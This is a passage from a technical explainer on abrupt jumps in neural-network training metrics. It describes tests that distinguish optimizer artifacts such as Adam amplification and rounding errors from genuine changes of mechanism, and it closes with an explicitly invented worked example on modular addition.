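The study also divided training into stages with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. It fitted the model to 14 statistics of the weights, including norms, variances and singular values. With five states, the 48 runs without loss spikes passed through the states in order. The two runs with spikes entered one of the states too early, skipped the usual next state and later returned to an earlier one. They departed from the usual order long before their benchmark scores fell.

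A change of state in this method is weak evidence of a new mechanism, because all 14 statistics come directly from the weights, and one oversized update can change many of them at once. In the spiking runs, the weights' singular values became more spread out, then their spread fell sharply as accuracy dropped. The drop in accuracy shows that the model's function changed, but van der Wal and colleagues did not test which internal parts were responsible. They suggest that linking the states to particular circuits may require interventions during training.

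The other 48 runs show that a model can pass through all the detected stages without a loss spike. Accuracy began to rise around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, close to the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activations contain information such as a word's part of speech. They report the probe results as averages over seeds, so the results can't show what happened when the two runs spiked. The timing of the benchmark changes is also uncertain, because after step 3,000 they measured accuracy only every 10,000 steps, and a spike can begin and end within a dozen steps.

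## Tests that tell an artifact from a change of mechanism

Researchers have identified at least part of the cause of most of the instabilities described so far, and several of these instabilities changed the network's predictions. But researchers have not reported testing a network's internal parts before and after an instability. They have tested the mechanism by intervention for the last two rows of the table, which are abrupt joint changes without a known instability. These are the formation of induction heads and a change in how language models attend to grammar, described by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*.

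| Case | Origin | Metrics that jumped | What persisted | Did the function change? | Mechanism measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam on a parabola | Decaying v | Loss, gradient, weight, updates | A larger v | Not lastingly | No internal parts to measure |
| Edge of stability | Curvature near 2/η | Loss, gradient, outputs, sharpness | A different training path | Gradually | No |
| Two-weight catapult | Curvature above 2/η | Loss, curvature, norm | Lower curvature and norm | Same final function as without it | No |
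| Norm cycles with batch normalization | Weight decay shrinks the norm | Loss, gradient, norm | A new weight direction | Yes, different errors | No |
| Slingshots with cross-entropy | Rounding in the loss, amplified by Adam | Norm, loss, features, test accuracy | Larger weight norms | Yes, for better or worse | No |
| Slingshots on sparse parity | Weight decay and a small v with hinge loss, unclear with cross-entropy | Loss, norm, update size | Lower test loss and LLC | Yes | No |
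| Delayed failures in language models | Logit drift and bf16 rounding | Logit norm, rounding error, loss | A higher loss | Yes, for the worse | No |
| Induction heads | Learning | Context use, prefix matching, loss | The new abilities | Yes | Yes, by removing heads and changing the architecture |
| Attention to grammar | Learning | Loss, attention pattern, grammar scores | The new abilities | Yes | Yes, by suppressing the pattern during training |

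### A joint change tested by intervention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with three random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Later in the drop, the models improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

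Three details count against an optimizer artifact. Learning rate warmup had ended by step 10,000. The two abilities improved one after the other, which a single oversized update would not easily explain. The jumps also remained abrupt when the team plotted them against the weight norm instead of the step number. Plotting them this way would have stretched them out if they had only reflected sudden growth in the norm.

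The timing still didn't show that the attention pattern caused the grammatical ability. Across seeds, the strength of the pattern did not even correlate with the models' capabilities. The team therefore changed the pattern during training by adding a term to the loss:

```
total loss = word-prediction loss + λ·Σ γ(i, j)
```

Here γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words i and j. A positive λ suppresses the pattern, and a negative λ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

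| Training | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance. This supports a weaker claim than Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. They acknowledge that the models eventually developed other ways to represent some of these grammatical abilities. The penalty may also have blocked other useful information that passes between the same words. Even so, the experiment shows that changing the internal pattern changed the ability, which simultaneous jumps alone could not have shown.

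### Step 1: log every step around the jump

For large models, a practical alternative to saving every step is to save the full training state at regular intervals and rerun the steps around the jump. The full state includes the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the random-number generator's state.

If every metric leaves its trend within a few steps, a single oversized update could be the cause. If the changes take hundreds of steps, one update can't explain them, but a growing oscillation or a norm cycle still could. The absence of a jump is also only weak evidence against a change of mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model can acquire individual abilities abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly.

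Change-point algorithms can locate jumps automatically. CUSUM adds up a metric's deviations from its expected value and flags a change when the sum passes a threshold. PELT divides a whole series into segments, with a penalty for each additional one. Neither can locate a change more precisely than the spacing of the logged values allows. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT to 19 checkpoints of a language model with 410 million parameters and found a change at step 256. The previous checkpoint was at step 128, so the change could have taken one step or more than a hundred.

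Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a simpler rule, which finds the time t at which the slope of a metric f increases most:

```
maximize  [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]
```

For five successive readings of 2, 2, 5, 2 and 2, this quantity is 3 at both the second and fourth readings. A brief spike therefore scores as highly as a lasting change from a flat line to a slope of 3. The rule also picks a point on every curve, however smooth.

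Alarms can also be late or false. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested CUSUM and two similar methods on training runs in which the quality of a network's representations declined at a known time. Even the best combinations of method and metric, chosen afterwards, raised an alarm within ten epochs for only 9 of the 26 declines. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

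A change point can also be interpreted in more than one way. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied these methods to a model's preference for grammatical sentences and interpreted each change point as a qualitative transition. An instability that disrupted the model's predictions could also produce a change point in that metric.

### Step 2: check the update size and v

The next step is to compare each layer's updates with those just before the jump, and to log Adam's second-moment estimate v and the share of weights whose √v is below ε. If the updates grow many times over while v is small, Adam amplified the disturbance. This doesn't show why the gradient grew. Rounding, weight decay, an unusual batch, or useful learning in a layer whose gradients had faded could have caused it.

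If the updates stay the same size, a single oversized step is unlikely, but the optimizer may still be unstable. Itin showed that when a gradient flips sign at every step for longer than the averaging window of v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, the size of Adam's step hardly depends on the size of the gradient. The updates can therefore look normal even when the gradient is large. Measuring the preconditioned curvature along the gradient helps detect such cases.

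### Step 3: see which metrics return

After the jump, each metric should be compared with its earlier trend, using averages over consecutive steps if it oscillates. The last value before the jump is a poor baseline, because some metrics drift for thousands of steps beforehand.

If every metric returns to its trend, the jump had no lasting effect on what those metrics measure, though the network may still answer differently on untested inputs. If some metrics don't return, the jump had a lasting effect, but this could be a longer weight vector, higher confidence or damage, so persistence is not evidence of a new mechanism. A new mechanism could also form without any lasting change in loss or accuracy, if it gives the same answers as the old one.

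### Step 4: remove function-preserving changes

The simplest way to compare checkpoints from before and after the jump is to run both on the same inputs, subtract the average logit from each set of logits and compare the results. If they match, the jump preserved the network's predictions on those inputs. If they differ only by a common factor, the network became more or less confident. Any other difference means that the function changed in some other way, though the mechanism may not have.

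This test can only detect differences that appear on the chosen inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A comparison on inputs without the trigger would miss the backdoor.

Comparing the weights directly has the opposite problem, because different weights can compute the same function. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing known symmetries first. For ReLU networks, *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) normalizes the weights to remove differences in scale and matches similar units to remove differences in order. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) covers a wider range of symmetries. For example, RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so rotating its input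 rotates its output, and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation.

If two checkpoints match after such an alignment, the jump preserved the network's function. A mismatch doesn't rule this out, because the search may have missed the best alignment. Reordering matters mainly for networks from separate runs, since a single update is unlikely to shuffle a network's units.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use networks whose outputs are polynomials in the inputs. This lets them calculate a score called tensor similarity exactly from the weights, without searching for an alignment. The score equals 1 only if one network's output is the same positive multiple of the other's for every input. On modular addition, they used the score to detect a gradual reorganization that continued after validation accuracy had jumped from chance to perfect.

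Tensor similarity doesn't work for ordinary transformers. By design, it is unaffected by changes that only scale all the logits. Two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms would also score 1.

### Step 5: rerun from an earlier checkpoint

A rerun can test a suspected cause. It can compute the loss in fp64 to test for rounding errors, reset Adam's state to test the role of its memory, or clip gradients to test whether large ones are needed. If the jump disappears, the suspected cause was probably necessary in that setting. If the jump remains, the suspected cause was not necessary, provided the change removed it. Clipping, for instance, hardly affects the tiny returning gradient that starts a slingshot.

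*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) gives a careful protocol for such comparisons. Truong continued 114 checkpoints of a small transformer, three times each, with and without a brief increase in weight decay. Both branches of each pair started from the same optimizer state and used the same batches. Before measuring anything, he ran some unchanged branches twice and required their weights, optimizer states and logits to match bit for bit. Equal accuracy would not have been enough, since different networks can have the same accuracy.

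Even with this protocol, a rerun with any change follows a different path. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny perturbations early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, though runs soon became less sensitive. In Truong's experiment, differences between checkpoints explained 93% of the relevant variation in the response after 500 steps, but only 53% after 2,000. The rest came from differences between repeated continuations of the same checkpoint. A jump could therefore disappear from a rerun by chance.

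Researchers can measure how often the jump occurs by continuing several copies of the run that differ only in batch order or other training noise. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as the spawning method. If nearly all of these copies jump and none of the fp64 copies do, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The intervention can also have side effects. A reset can itself cause a spike, and clipping reduces the effective learning rate. Itin found that a modified version of the Muon optimizer improved ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. When he gave ordinary Muon the same effective learning rates, the advantage fell to 0.10 points, too small to distinguish from zero with five seeds.

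Removing a spike may also remove a real change that the spike triggered. If the rerun never develops the new mechanism, either the mechanism needed the spike or the intervention blocked it in some other way. If the rerun does develop it, the spike was unnecessary, although it may have sped up learning. Both runs should therefore continue until performance levels off. They should start from a checkpoint well before the jump, because Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues got their worst models when they switched off the attention penalty mid-transition.

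### Step 6: compare with random displacements

Moving the weights in random directions, by the same distance in each layer as the real update, tests whether the update's size alone could explain the jump. If the random moves cause the same jump, there is no evidence that the update's direction mattered, but if only the real update causes it, the direction did matter.

A larger effect than that of a random displacement is only weak evidence of learning. In a network with a million weights, a random displacement typically changes a metric, to first order, about a thousand times less than an equally long step along that metric's gradient. A stricter control lengthens an ordinary earlier update to match the length of the real displacement. Resetting the optimizer after each displacement, including the real one, separates the effect of the displacement from Adam's response to it.

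### Step 7: intervene on the suspected circuit

The last test compares two checkpoints, taken from the calm phases before and after the jump. Researchers switch off the suspected circuit in both and compare the damage with that from removing other components of similar size. If removing the circuit does specific harm only after the jump, the network came to depend on it between the two checkpoints, so the mechanism changed. If the harm is the same at both checkpoints, the test gives no evidence that the circuit changed, though another part of the network may have.

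Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues caution against relying only on such tests, because removing a component that has lost its original purpose can still disrupt others that have adapted to its presence. The test also doesn't show whether the network needed the component while learning. Suppressing the component during training, as they did with attention, provides evidence of this.

### How many independent witnesses?

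Researchers can estimate how many independent witnesses a set of metrics contains from the correlations between their step-to-step changes during calm training. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The effective number is

```
pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ
N  = exp(−Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ)
```

N is 6 for six uncorrelated metrics and 1.5 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Calculating the correlations from changes in the metrics instead of their raw values keeps shared long-term trends from inflating them.

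Truong applied the same formula to 15 descriptors of a network's weights, representations and gradients, after removing what weight norm, training loss and test loss could predict. These three conventional metrics predicted most of the variation in nearly all the descriptors, with a median of about 90%. The remaining variation had an effective number of 4.5, but it was small for most descriptors, so together they add less evidence than four or five strong independent metrics would.

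The descriptors also seemed to help match checkpoints from different runs that would respond similarly, reducing the mismatch by 16%. But in 30 of 100 control trials, Truong got at least as large an improvement after scrambling the part of the descriptors that the conventional metrics couldn't predict. A new metric can therefore look informative largely because it tracks the norm and the loss.

N can also be too high. Heavy measurement noise makes a metric look independent of the others, and metrics that vary separately in calm training can still respond to the same oversized update. A useful check is to multiply one update by 40 in a copy of the run. If every metric jumps, then the metrics jumping together in the original run can't distinguish a new mechanism from an oversized update, whatever N is.

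### Comparing jump times across seeds

Some optimizer explanations can be tested by the timing of jumps. If v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, must decay by a fixed factor before a jump, changing β₂ from 0.999 to 0.998 should halve the delay between the gradients fading and the jump. Doubling the weight decay should also roughly halve the length of norm cycles. If the jump reflects learning, it should coincide with a change in a separate measure of the network's progress on the task, such as the restricted loss of a known circuit, and changing the amount of training data should shift both by a similar amount.

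The learning rate is a poor choice for this test, because raising it can speed up both learning and the instability. Test accuracy is a poor measure of learning if it is one of the metrics that jumped, because the measured time of learning would then automatically match the time of the jump.

The unit of analysis is the seed, not the metric or the individual spike. Truong treated two runs with the same seed but different weight decay as a single unit because they shared their initial weights and batches. Such pairs help test whether a setting moves the jump. If the setting had no effect, each seed's jump would be equally likely to move earlier or later. The jumps in five seeds would then all move in the same direction about one time in 16, so this test needs at least six seeds to reach the usual 5% threshold.

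One can test whether the jumps are linked to learning by shuffling the learning times among seeds trained with the same settings. If the real learning times match the jump times much better than the shuffled ones do, jumps and learning are related beyond the effect of the settings. The analysis must include runs without a jump, and the order of the data should vary between seeds.

### An invented example

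The following case and all its numbers are invented. A small transformer is learning modular addition with the standard fp32 loss. Around step 40,000, six metrics jump:

| Metric | Step 30,000 | Step 39,990 | Step 40,004 | Step 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 4.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gradient norm | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Sharpness | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 80 | 0.0006 |
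| Average logit | −8 | −60 | −9 | −8 |
| Weight norm | 50 | 58 | 63 | 63 |
| Test accuracy | 40% | 41% | 2% | 58% |

In calm training, changes in the first four metrics correlate at 0.9 with one another. Changes in the other two, weight norm and test accuracy, correlate at 0.6, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The effective number of independent metrics is therefore 2.8. When the researchers enlarge one update in a copy of the run, all six metrics jump, so the joint jump alone doesn't favor a new mechanism over an oversized update.

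1. **Logging.** The metrics jump within four steps, but the average logit has been drifting for thousands.
2. **Update size.** The updates grow 40-fold at step 40,000, while √v in the last layer is below ε. Adam has amplified a returning gradient.
3. **Return.** Four metrics return to their values at step 30,000. Compared only with step 39,990, the average logit would seem to have changed permanently.
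4. **Function.** After the average logit is subtracted, the predictions still differ, and 24% of the test answers have changed. The jump has changed the function.
5. **Reruns.** From step 35,000, seven of eight copies with different batch orders jump, but none of eight copies with an fp64 loss do. By step 60,000, both groups reach about 75% test accuracy, though the copies that jumped get there sooner. Rounding was necessary for the jump, but the jump was not necessary for the accuracy.
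6. **Random displacements.** After recovery, test accuracy averages 52%. Most of the gain from 41% to 58% therefore doesn't depend on the update's direction.
7. **Intervention.** Removing the frequencies that the addition circuit uses reduces test accuracy to about 1% at both step 39,990 and step 42,000. Removing other frequencies has little effect.

The most likely explanation is that a rounding error triggered the jump, and the jump sped up learning in a network that already relied on the addition circuit. If removing the frequencies had done no harm at step 39,990 but had ruined performance at step 42,000, the mechanism would have changed between those steps. In that case, repeating the removal in the fp64 copies would show whether the change would have happened without the spike.
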